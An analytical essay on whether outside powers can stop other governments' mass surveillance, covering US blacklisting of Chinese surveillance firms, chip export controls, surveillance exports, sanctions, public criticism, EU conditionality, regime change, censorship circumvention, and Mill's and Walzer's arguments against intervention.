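Few governments make every part of a surveillance system, so a foreign supplier can refuse to sell them some of it. The supplier may want to stop the surveillance, to make it slower and more expensive, or only to avoid taking part. The last aim is the easiest to achieve, because a company that sells nothing to the police in Xinjiang isn't helping them, whatever they buy elsewhere. But the claim that outside powers cannot prevent surveillance is about stopping or slowing it, and whether a refusal does either depends on what the buyer can get from somebody else.

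### The Xinjiang blacklist

In October 2019 the United States added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, a register of foreign bodies that exporters may not supply without a licence. Twenty belonged to the police in Xinjiang, including the regional security bureau and a police college. The other eight were companies, among them the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) linked all 28 to mass detention and "high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. For most goods, officials would refuse a licence by default.

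Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said the listing would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. This promise covers only American technology, so the United States could keep it even if the surveillance continued with parts from elsewhere.

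The list covers only American goods and some foreign goods that contain American parts or technology, so a listed company can often buy a similar part from another country. It also doesn't stop anyone from buying a listed company's cameras. In September 2025 the United States extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but suspended the change within weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

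### What became of the listed companies

Most of the large companies on the list kept growing. Their annual reports give these revenues, in billions of yuan:

| Company | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | 49.8 | 81.4 | 92.5 |
| Dahua | 23.7 | 32.8 | 32.2 |
| iFlytek | 7.9 | 18.3 | 23.3 |
| SenseTime | 1.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

Hikvision had used chips from American companies such as Nvidia and Intel, but cameras don't need the most advanced chips, and the company could find others. Its profit hardly grew, from about 11.4 billion yuan in 2018 to 12.0 billion in 2024, so the pressure may have reduced its earnings. It lost business in several Western countries, and in 2025 Canada ordered it to close its operations there. But Chinese local governments were also short of money in those years, and nobody knows how much Hikvision would have earned without the listing.

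The pressure may have affected what Hikvision did in Xinjiang. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2024 that the company had ended surveillance contracts with five local authorities there. By then the cameras had been up for years, and other Chinese companies could maintain them.

In December 2021, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, days before the company was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, then raised about $740 million later that month with help from Chinese state-backed investors. Its revenue fell after 2021 as cities bought less of its software, and by 2024 most of its revenue came from generative AI. In 2024, Megvii gave up its plan to list in Shanghai. Sanctions probably made it harder for both companies to raise money, but both were already losing a lot of money.

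Blacklisting worked much better against Sandvine, a Canadian company whose equipment inspects internet traffic. The United States listed it in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for mass monitoring and censorship of the web. Sandvine promised to leave 56 countries, and the United States took it off the list that October. Sandvine depended on Western suppliers, investors and customers, whereas Hikvision's biggest customers were in China and wanted it to survive.

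### American chip rules in late 2026

Since 2022 the United States has also restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that train and run large AI models. It relaxed these limits in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to sell the Nvidia H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming they should refuse. A seller's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half its shipments of that chip to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The seller doesn't have to certify anything about how the buyer treats Chinese citizens, though the Entity List still applies.

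In late 2026 China was restricting imports of chips that the US government had been willing to license, to reduce its dependence on American technology. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November it announced that it was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason, but around 600,000 of its H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government hadn't approved large-scale imports.

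Chinese companies could also rent chips they couldn't buy. American officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. Social media companies and online shops may still rent chips for recommending posts and products.

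Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that they will reach unauthorised users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Washington had tried a more cooperative approach in 2024, offering to approve foreign data centres in advance if the host country promised to keep the technology "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

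The Bureau's examples of the harm it wants to prevent are weapons, cyber-attacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation, all threats to the United States. They don't include a government watching its own people. Any effect on surveillance is therefore incidental, and Washington may bargain it away for other reasons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, and chip controls were still in dispute afterwards, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

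### How many chips surveillance needs

Matching faces takes very little computing. Suppose that each of China's 1.4 billion people passes ten cameras a day, and that each camera finds faces with a small built-in chip, as many now do. Turning a face into numbers that software can compare takes roughly 25 billion operations, which adds up to 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations a day for the whole country. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. At a tenth of that speed, it would do 8.6 × 10¹⁸ a day, so about 40 of them would be enough.

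Other tasks need far more:

| Task, for all of China | Assumptions | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching faces that the cameras have found | 14 billion faces a day | about 40 |
| Reading transcripts of everything people say | 12,700 words each a day; a language model that uses 10 billion parameters at a time | about 55,000 |
| Finding the faces centrally instead | 600 million cameras, five frames a second, 10 billion operations a frame | about 300,000 |

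These are rough estimates, and rush hours would increase the number of chips needed for matching. But even several hundred chips would fit in a few dozen servers, which is a small shipment to smuggle. The new American rule on renting has a threshold equal to roughly 760 H200s, and a Chinese company could match every face in the country several times over without reaching it.

Russia shows that an embargo may do little at this scale. Reuters reported in 2023 that Moscow's face-recognition network used Nvidia and Intel chips, and that such chips kept reaching Russia through third parties after both companies had stopped selling there. The software came from Russian developers. Firms in China, Japan and France also make accurate face-recognition software, so a government refused by one can try another. It can also start from models that researchers have put online for anyone to download, which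 export licensing cannot withdraw.

Reading everyone's words is harder to do with a few smuggled chips, so a chip shortage could hinder surveillance, especially of the whole population. But a government that read only the conversations of the 1% it worried about most would need about 550 chips. Chip limits may therefore push a government towards watching selected people, in which case most people would be watched less but its critics would still be watched. This effect may not last, because if the cost of analysis falls tenfold each year, as Patel expects, reading everyone's words would take about 5,500 chips next year.

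### What chip limits do reach

China can already make enough chips for much of this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that a single data centre in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, all of it from Huawei's Ascend chips. On the assumptions in the table, two thirds of that computing power would be enough to read everything that people in China say, once other machines had transcribed it. Beijing might not want to use it that way, since Chinese companies are short of chips for everything else.

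Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts Horinger at only about 7% of the capacity of one of the largest American sites. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that Huawei has virtually no chance of closing the gap. It calculates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029.

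Chip limits constrain China mostly in training the most advanced models and serving them to huge numbers of users. Running a trained model is easier, and police need to do that far more than they need to train one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported earlier that the Chinese company DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed training of its next model. By December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

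Critics say the controls speed up this substitution. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips starting to run popular models and even to train some. Restrictions can't be the only cause, because Beijing also turned away H200s that it could have had. But Washington can no longer threaten to cut off any buyer that moves to Huawei.

### Why governments buy

Most countries can't build these systems at home, but they can buy from several suppliers, which limits the power any one supplier has over them. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, covers 1,636 deals for AI products between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 201 of the facial recognition deals, and American companies made 128.

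Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years when they had unrest at home. They were no more likely than others to buy AI from the United States or other advanced technology from China. Their political institutions also tended to get worse around the time of the purchases. The study can't show that the software caused this, since a government that is becoming more repressive may buy it for that reason. But the timing suggests that buyers sought the technology when they felt threatened.

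The political scientist Sheena Greitens reached a similar view of demand in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020). She found Chinese surveillance and policing systems in at least 80 countries, including democracies. China had its own reasons to promote them, but many buyers were mayors and police chiefs who wanted to reduce crime and liked the price. American warnings about authoritarianism do not provide these officials with another way to reduce crime.

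Uganda's government had both motives. After gunmen killed the police spokesman, Andrew Felix Kaweesi, in March 2017, President Yoweri Museveni called for cameras in the country's towns. Reuters reported in August 2019 that the police had bought a system from Huawei for $126 million. Opposition politicians said at the time that the government would use it to track them before the 2021 election. In November 2020 the authorities arrested Bobi Wine, a singer who was running for president. More than 50 people died as security forces put down the protests that followed in Kampala and elsewhere. The police then said they were using camera footage to find protesters and had arrested more than 800 people.

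The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 over its dealings with Iran, but that did not keep Huawei's cameras out of Uganda. Ordinary Ugandans did not choose the cameras in a vote, though many had good reason to want the police to catch murderers.

In Serbia, local opponents achieved more. The interior ministry announced in 2019 that it would install about a thousand Huawei cameras with face recognition in Belgrade. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, asked for the documents, and volunteers mapped the cameras. The government twice proposed a law that would have let the police use live face recognition, and withdrew it after public criticism in 2021 and 2022. The cameras stayed up, but opponents had delayed the legal power to use them for face recognition, which no supplier had done. They could do this because Serbia still had journalists, campaigners and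 a data protection commissioner who could object in public.

### What Europe bans at home and sells abroad

The European Union's export law, Regulation 2021/821, mentions human rights directly. It lets governments require a licence for "cyber-surveillance items" that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, even if the items are on no control list. Exporters who discover such a use through their own checks must tell the authorities. But the regulation covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems. Spyware clearly fits this definition, and face-recognition software sometimes does, according to guidelines that the European Commission published in 2024. Ordinary street cameras probably don't, because they are in plain view.

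Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act (2024) has banned some kinds of social scoring and the building of face databases by scraping pictures from the internet. It also bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. These bans apply to selling or using a system within the EU. The Act doesn't stop a European company from making a banned system and selling it only abroad, including to foreign police, though the export regulation may restrict such sales.

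Amnesty International wanted the Act to ban such exports. Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that these rules belong in export law, and that buyers would go to China anyway. The second point is often true, but it would excuse almost any sale, and it weakens Europe's case when Europe asks other suppliers to hold back.

European companies have made such sales. Amnesty reported in 2020 that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had sold face-recognition equipment to the Shanghai police. It also found that the Swedish company Axis had supplied cameras for Chinese surveillance projects, and that the Dutch company Noldus had sold emotion-recognition software to Chinese public security bodies. EU law did not require licences for any of these sales at the time.

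American companies have long supplied surveillance technology to other countries, including China. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that American firms supplied AI surveillance technology to 32 countries and Chinese firms to 63. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that American companies had helped design and equip China's police surveillance over two decades. In one case, the Chinese company Landasoft sold i2, a program that helps police find links between people, for IBM. After the companies stopped working together, Landasoft developed similar software and sold it to police in Xinjiang.

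## Sanctions, criticism, force and information from abroad

An outside power that can't keep cameras and chips out of a country may still try to change what its government wants. It can punish the government with sanctions, criticise it in public, or make better behaviour a condition of joining an organisation such as the European Union. It can also overthrow the government by force or inform the population directly. Researchers have studied these methods, but mostly in disputes about wars, prisoners and elections, so their findings apply only partly to surveillance.

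### Economic sanctions

In Devpolicy's *The human rights effect of economic sanctions* (2023), the political scientist Dursun Peksen describes how sanctions are supposed to weaken a repressive government. With less money, it can no longer buy loyalty with high salaries, better housing and luxury goods, so some supporters change sides. Ordinary people become poorer, blame the government and join its opponents. Sanctions might also work more simply, if ministers decide that a camera network isn't worth the lost trade.

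The best-known attempt to count how often sanctions succeed is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, whose third edition (2007) draws on 174 case studies. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. In an earlier edition, which covered 1914 to 1990, 40 of 115 cases, or about a third, counted as successes.

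Robert Pape, another political scientist, reviewed those 40 cases and accepted only five as successes, which would make the success rate about 4%. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, Pape argued that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target never made the demanded concessions in eight, that six were trade disputes, and that three were too unclear to count. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, objected that sanctions can contribute to a result without achieving it alone, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the gap between 4% and a third comes from disagreement over how much credit sanctions deserve when other pressure was also applied. In 2019, the American think tank CNAS put the academic consensus at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20% for most targeted ones, such as bans on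 selling luxury goods.

Sanctions also tend to succeed less often when they demand more, and giving up a surveillance system that helps keep a government in power is a major demand. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions worked in about half of the cases with modest aims, such as freeing a prisoner, but in only about 30% of those that aimed to change a regime.

These rates mostly leave out threats that worked, because a government that gives in to a threat is never sanctioned. Suppose outside powers threaten 100 governments with sanctions, 40 give in at once, and 20 of the other 60 give in after sanctions begin. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of 33%, although 60 of the 100 governments gave in. But some of the 40 might have changed their policy anyway, and outsiders can't easily tell how many.

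Sanctions may also make repression worse. *Better or worse* (Peksen, 2009) found that they weakened protection from torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, even when the aim was to improve human rights. Sanctions did more harm when they were extensive rather than selective, and when several countries imposed them rather than one. *Economic Sanctions and Political Repression* (Peksen and Drury, 2009) found a similar loss of political freedom. *Revisiting the Causal Links between Economic Sanctions and Human Rights Violations* (Liou, Murdie and Peksen, 2021) traced the harm partly to unrest, which governments put down, and partly to lost revenue, which left governments less able to supervise their security forces.

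The size of this harm is still disputed. Governments that are already becoming more repressive are more likely to attract sanctions, so the same pattern could appear even if sanctions did no harm. Economists who adjusted for this found no damage to political rights from American sanctions. For surveillance, the link with unrest is the most worrying part, because Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police bought more facial recognition after unrest. Sanctions that cause unrest could therefore increase demand for the technology they are supposed to discourage.

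Sanctions on individual officials harm the population much less. In July 2020 the US Treasury froze any American assets of Chen Quanguo, the Communist Party secretary in Xinjiang, and of the regional police. The EU, Britain and Canada sanctioned Xinjiang officials in March 2021. China immediately sanctioned ten Europeans in response, including members of the European Parliament, and the Parliament then stopped work on an investment agreement with China. Chen left Xinjiang that December, but nothing suggests that the sanctions were the reason, and the monitoring continued.

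### Public criticism

Foreign criticism could tell people about abuses that their own media hide and lead them to demand change, but the Chinese government does not always act as if it feared this. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) found that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported at least 228 separate instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011. Most of the pressure it reported came from the United States, especially when relations were tense.

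Two experiments suggest why the party might want people to hear it. In 2016, Gruffydd-Jones (2022), in *Hostile Forces*, told some of 1,200 Chinese internet users that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China. In 2018, some of another 1,211 read that the authorities had closed a women's centre, and others read the same news along with American demands to reopen it. American pressure reduced support for women's rights both times:

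| Experiment | What people said or did | Effect of American pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Said women's rights were not good enough | −6.6 points |
| 2016 | Were willing to sign a petition | −7.7 points |
| 2018 | "Liked" an activist group's post | −9.5 points |
| 2018 | Chose a women's group to receive a donation | −12.4 points |

These effects are fairly large, given that women were only about 12 points more likely than men to say women's rights were not good enough. The backlash was strongest among patriotic people, who were often liberal, urban and well educated, and might otherwise have supported the activists.

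The same criticism from the African Union had no effect, and American criticism did not backfire when it blamed China's leaders instead of the country. People who read only that the centre had closed became, if anything, slightly more concerned. But Chinese state media rarely report criticism that comes from friendly countries or targets leaders personally, so the public seldom hears the kinds that don't backfire.

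Experiments like these also make people read criticism they might never have chosen to read. *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones 2026) reports a 2021 experiment that asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three articles they would like to read. Each then received, at random, either American criticism of China's early response to Covid or an article about monster films. The criticism had almost no effect on the third of participants who had wanted to read it. Among the others, who tended to be more nationalist, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and belief that China is a democracy by about 5. It also made them 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into the Covid response. A government that wants a backlash may therefore have to spread the criticism itself, which may also increase support for independent inquiries.

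The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in Public Seminar's *Why "Naming and Shaming" Is a Tactic That Often Backfires* that people find criticism from an ally more believable, but that governments mostly criticise rivals because they risk little by doing so. Western governments condemned a 2009 Ugandan bill against homosexuality, and some suspended aid. Many Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of independence, and parliament passed it. A court struck the law down in 2014 on a technicality, but Uganda passed another in 2023 that includes the death penalty.

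Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, concludes that shaming is least likely to misfire when it concerns specific behaviour that people can change, comes from inside the group, and does not condemn popular attitudes. openDemocracy's *Shaming and blaming* reports that criticism by human rights organisations can change what states do, with the right partners and under the right conditions.

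Foreign critics have a harder time persuading people about surveillance that most of them support. Someone who likes the cameras in their street may hear an attack on China's "surveillance state" as contempt for people like them. An account of how the police used those cameras to find one peaceful protester gives them less reason to feel insulted. Evidence they can check themselves would also help. When Gruffydd-Jones and his assistants interviewed people in an eastern Chinese city, who could see the smog themselves, most accepted foreign criticism of air pollution whoever made it. Surveillance is harder to check, because people can see the cameras but not what the police do with the recordings.

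Criticism can still help individuals. In 2015 Chinese police held five feminist activists for over a month, then released them on bail after international protests and private appeals from UN officials. In a study of political prisoners, Gruffydd-Jones recounts that China freed Wei Jingsheng, its most famous dissident, in September 1993, nine days before the vote on who would host the 2000 Olympics. China lost the vote, and the police arrested Wei again the following year.

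### Conditions for joining the EU or the Council of Europe

Pressure has worked best on governments that want something only their critics can give them. In 1997 the EU refused to open membership talks with Slovakia because its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, governed in an authoritarian way. Slovaks voted his government out the next year, partly for domestic reasons, and the country joined in 2004. Judith Kelley's *Ethnic Politics in Europe* (2004) compared how Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania treated their minorities. Governments that faced strong opposition at home rarely changed their laws when foreigners only tried to persuade them, but often did when membership depended on it. Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier found that such conditions work only if the offer of membership is believable and rulers can comply without losing power.

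EU membership conditions have had some effect on surveillance. Serbia, which wants to join, passed a data protection law in 2018 that closely followed the EU's own. The next year Serbia's data protection commissioner used it to reject the interior ministry's assessment of its plan for face-recognition cameras in Belgrade. The EU had indirectly given opponents of the cameras a law to use against them, though it had not told Serbia to give the cameras up.

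The EU has less leverage over a country once it has joined, because membership is the main reward it can offer. Hungary joined in 2004. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found that Hungarian law violated the right to privacy because it let a minister authorise secret surveillance without an independent check. Hungary left the law largely unchanged, and in 2021 journalists revealed that Hungarian reporters and lawyers were among the targets of the spyware Pegasus. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights only if all the other members agree that it has seriously and persistently broken the EU's basic values, so a single ally can block the suspension. The EU can also withhold money, and in December 2022 it froze about €6.3 billion for Hungary, but over corruption and public contracts. Surveillance is particularly difficult for the EU to address because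 its treaties leave national security to each member state.

The Council of Europe, the larger organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has even less to offer or withhold. Russia joined in 1996 and stopped executing prisoners that year. But in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found inadequate safeguards in a Russian system that gave the security services direct access to mobile phone calls. The next year, Russia passed a law requiring phone companies to store the contents of calls and messages for up to six months. The Council lost its remaining influence over Russia when it expelled the country in 2022 for invading Ukraine.

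### Force

Overthrowing a government removes the people who ordered the surveillance, but democracy doesn't usually follow. In *Forced to Be Free*, Monten and Downes examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which foreign powers replaced a government. Even when the foreign power sponsored elections, democracy took hold only in countries that were already economically developed and fairly homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. West Germany after 1945 fits this description much better than Afghanistan after 2001. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, they add that weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow but the least likely to become democratic.

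In Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Downes reports that more than 40% of countries where outsiders imposed a new regime had a civil war within ten years. Some of these countries were already unstable, so outsiders did not necessarily cause every war. Using two centuries of cases, Downes (2023) concludes in *Catastrophic Success* that imposed regime change does make civil war more likely. It also did not make later conflict between the intervening country and its target less likely, although that is often one of the aims.

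Even a successful new democracy might keep the cameras, since democracies use them too. An occupying army also has a reason to build its own surveillance, because it needs to know who people are. American and allied forces in Afghanistan collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs on a large scale, and in 2021 the Taliban captured some of the equipment. The BBC reported that by early 2025 the Taliban were running about 90,000 cameras in Kabul.

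Attacks that leave a government in place can make it more controlling. When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, the authorities cut the country off from the internet for about 88 days. VPNLab.io's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) says this was the longest blackout recorded in 16 annual reports by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights. The attackers were not trying to stop surveillance, but the episode shows how a government under attack may respond. Nobody is seriously considering using force to stop surveillance in a nuclear power such as China.

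### Access to uncensored information

Outsiders can also help people get round censorship and judge their government for themselves, but unblocking foreign news may not be enough. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied university students in Beijing between 2015 and 2017 and gave a random group of them free tools for reaching blocked websites for 18 months. Nearly half never used the tools, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites.

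Some students also received four months of encouragement, first through newsletters about foreign websites and then through news quizzes with small cash prizes. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, these students went from almost never reading the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week. American subscribers spend about 12.9 minutes a week on the newspaper's website. The students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of those newly exposed to foreign news later paid to keep their access.

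A few minutes a week had a considerable effect. Compared with students who had no uncensored access, these students were 42% more likely to know about events such as the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, trusted the Chinese government 21% less and were 64% more likely to plan to study abroad. They were no more likely to plan to protest. When Chen and Yang ranked all the students on their knowledge, attitudes and plans combined, the typical encouraged student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, a clear but limited shift.

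What they learned spread slowly. If one student knew about a censored event from foreign news, a roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that giving many more students free access would not inform the whole student population, but encouraging all of them to use it would. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to look.

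The experiment didn't ask about cameras or social credit, but uncensored news could well affect opinions of surveillance too, since the students whom Xu and colleagues told about the punishment of critics became less keen on social credit. Such news might not always lower support. Haifeng Huang and Yao-Yao Yeh found in 2017 that some foreign articles about other countries made Chinese readers think better of China. Getting round censorship can also be dangerous for people under heavy surveillance. The police app that Human Rights Watch studied in Xinjiang treated the use of a VPN, a common tool for reaching blocked sites, as suspicious.

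The United States has paid for much of this kind of software. The Guardian's *US funding for global internet freedom 'effectively gutted'* (2026) put American spending on internet freedom at well over $500 million in a decade, including $94 million in 2024. In 2025, the programme's staff resigned or lost their jobs, and its main grant-making office issued no money. The Open Technology Fund, a non-profit group that helps direct about half of the money, went to court. A judge released nearly $20 million to it in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Fund Succeeds in Bid for US Agency's Payments* (2025). In March 2026, the judge ruled that it must receive $43.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026).

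The Foundation for American Innovation's *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund* reports that the fund's tools had as many as 46 million monthly users in the 2024 financial year, five times the 2021 level. If the fund directed half of the $94 million, that comes to roughly $1 per monthly user, including money spent on other work. This is far cheaper than the other methods, but governments are making the tools harder to use. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) describes increasing blocking of VPNs and their removal from app stores. VPNs also don't work when the government cuts the internet connection altogether, as in Iran.

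### How the methods compare

No study has compared all of these methods as ways to reduce surveillance. The table gives a rough judgement from the evidence about their other uses:

| Method | Likely effect on surveillance | Cost to the population | Risk of backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sanctions | Small, and may increase demand for it | High | High |
| Sanctions on officials | Small | Low | Moderate, mostly from the government |
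| Public criticism | Small, though it may free some prisoners | Low | High from a rival, lower from a friend |
| Membership conditions | Possibly large before a country joins, small afterwards | Low | Moderate |
| Force | Unpredictable | Extremely high | Very high |
| Uncensored information | Slow, through public opinion | Low, unless police punish users | Low |

The success rates behind these judgements are hard to compare because each method is used on different kinds of governments. Countries that apply to join the EU are often ready to change already, which makes membership conditions look more powerful than they are. Private appeals that succeed may never become public, so the campaigns researchers can study include a larger share of stubborn governments. Invaders tend to choose weak states, where democracy was unlikely anyway.

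Membership conditions seem the most promising, but the governments that watch their people most closely rarely try to join an organization that would require them to stop. Outsiders can get information to some of those people without assuming that they are wrong to accept surveillance. If they could read the arguments against surveillance and still wanted it, their government would have much better evidence of consent than it has now.

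## Self-determination and the case against interference

Even if one of these methods let a foreign government switch off another country's face-matching network cheaply and without hurting anyone, that government would still have to explain why the decision was its to make. Governments under criticism usually answer that a people should choose its own political arrangements without outside interference. Philosophers have defended that answer with different arguments, some of which would protect nearly every state and others only states that treat their people reasonably well.

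### Mill's case for letting people free themselves

In the year he published *On Liberty*, Mill also asked whether a free country may help another people to overthrow its own rulers. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) he answered that, as a general rule, it may not:

1. Free institutions survive only where people are determined to keep them. Otherwise whoever controls the army and the treasury will abolish them or reduce them to empty forms.
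2. The only good evidence of that determination is that enough people to win the contest will "brave labour and danger" for their freedom.
3. The struggle itself helps to create the determination, because people grow attached to what they have fought for.
4. So freedom that foreigners hand over is unlikely to last, and foreigners can seldom be sure that they are doing the people any good.

The poor record of imposed regime change gives this some support. Mill still allowed outsiders to take the rebels' side publicly, fight in self-defence, and step in when another foreign power was already helping the government. In 1849 Russia had sent troops to help Austria crush a Hungarian revolt, and Mill thought England would have acted honourably by threatening to fight for the Hungarians. The free-trade politician Richard Cobden, in *Nonintervention*, wanted a stricter rule under which no state could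 interfere by force in another's domestic affairs without its consent, even to do it good.

Mill treated any government that depends on foreign support as if it were a foreign ruler, which is awkward for countries that sell surveillance equipment. Uganda's police bought cameras from Huawei and later used footage to look for protesters, so foreign technology helped one side in a domestic contest. An ordinary sale is far less intrusive than an invasion, and Uganda's government did not depend on the cameras to survive. But a country that refuses to sell such a system avoids strengthening the government. By Mill's reasoning, export controls are therefore easier to defend than sanctions meant to force a change of policy.

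### The exception for "barbarians"

Mill applied his rule only to peoples he considered civilised. He wrote that "barbarians" would not follow the rules in return and would probably benefit from conquest. In his view, they had no rights as nations, except to treatment that would prepare them to become nations.

Mill had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and his main example was Oude, or Awadh, a kingdom in northern India that the Company annexed in 1856. He considered the annexation an overdue duty to people whose rulers had governed them appallingly. The next year, Awadh became one of the main centres of a huge rebellion against British rule. By Mill's test, people willing to face such danger to remove a government should have had a strong claim to decide for themselves.

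Mill's exception for peoples he considered backward undermines his rule against intervention, which rests on how badly foreigners judge what is good for another people. If they judge badly, they can't be trusted to decide which peoples are too backward for the rule to cover. His claim that imposed freedom tends not to last can apply to everyone, without the exception. A critic who says today that a population is too indoctrinated to have a real opinion about cameras is making a claim similar to Mill's that some peoples aren't ready for freedom, and should have much better evidence than he had.

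### What the absence of a revolt shows

Heavy surveillance also weakens Mill's test of readiness. Suppose that 20 people need a month to plan a protest, and that it fails if the police identify any of them. If the police have a 1% chance of identifying each person during that month, and the chances are independent, all 20 escape notice about 82% of the time. With a 10% chance, they all escape about 12% of the time, and with a 20% chance, only about 1%. The planners are equally brave in each case, so a lack of protests may reflect effective surveillance rather than a lack of courage.

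Mill could reply, and almost exactly does, that a free people has to be able to defeat whatever force its rulers can raise at home. But then the result of the test depends on the government's equipment as well as the people's love of liberty. The Iranians who protested in January 2026 showed that they would brave danger, and they lost because the government was willing to kill them in enormous numbers.

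### Walzer's presumption of fit

The American political theorist Michael Walzer adapted Mill's argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and answered four critics in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980). He relies less than Mill on whether people are ready for freedom and more on what foreigners can know. Foreigners haven't lived through a country's history and can't easily judge its loyalties and resentments. Walzer concludes that they must presume some "fit" between a community and its government, even an undemocratic one, and must not make war on the country.

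Walzer therefore separates two kinds of legitimacy. If a government is illegitimate at home, its citizens may rebel. They may also decide not to, because they think a revolt would fail, are used to the government, or are loyal to its leaders. Foreigners who invade on their behalf take that decision away from them, so the citizens' right to rebel does not give foreigners a right to invade.

The presumption gives way in three kinds of case:

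- A distinct community within the state is in active revolt, as in a war of national liberation.
- Another foreign power has already intervened in a civil war, in which case others may support the opposite side.
- The government is massacring or enslaving people. In 1980 Walzer added the expulsion of very large numbers.

Walzer tests the idea with an imaginary case. A country he calls Algeria has a harsh religious dictatorship with deep roots in its history. Sweden could put a chemical in the water that would turn all Algerians into contented social democrats, with no memory of having lost anything. Nobody would die, and by Swedish standards everyone would be better off. Walzer is certain that Sweden should not do it, because Algerians value their own religion and politics even though they never chose them from a set of alternatives.

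Many readers will share that reaction, but they may object more to the drugging than to foreigners doing it. It would be just as wrong for Algeria's own government to drug its people into contentment. A government that uses monitoring to remove every organiser before anyone hears them also interferes with the political process Walzer wants to protect, though less completely than the chemical would.

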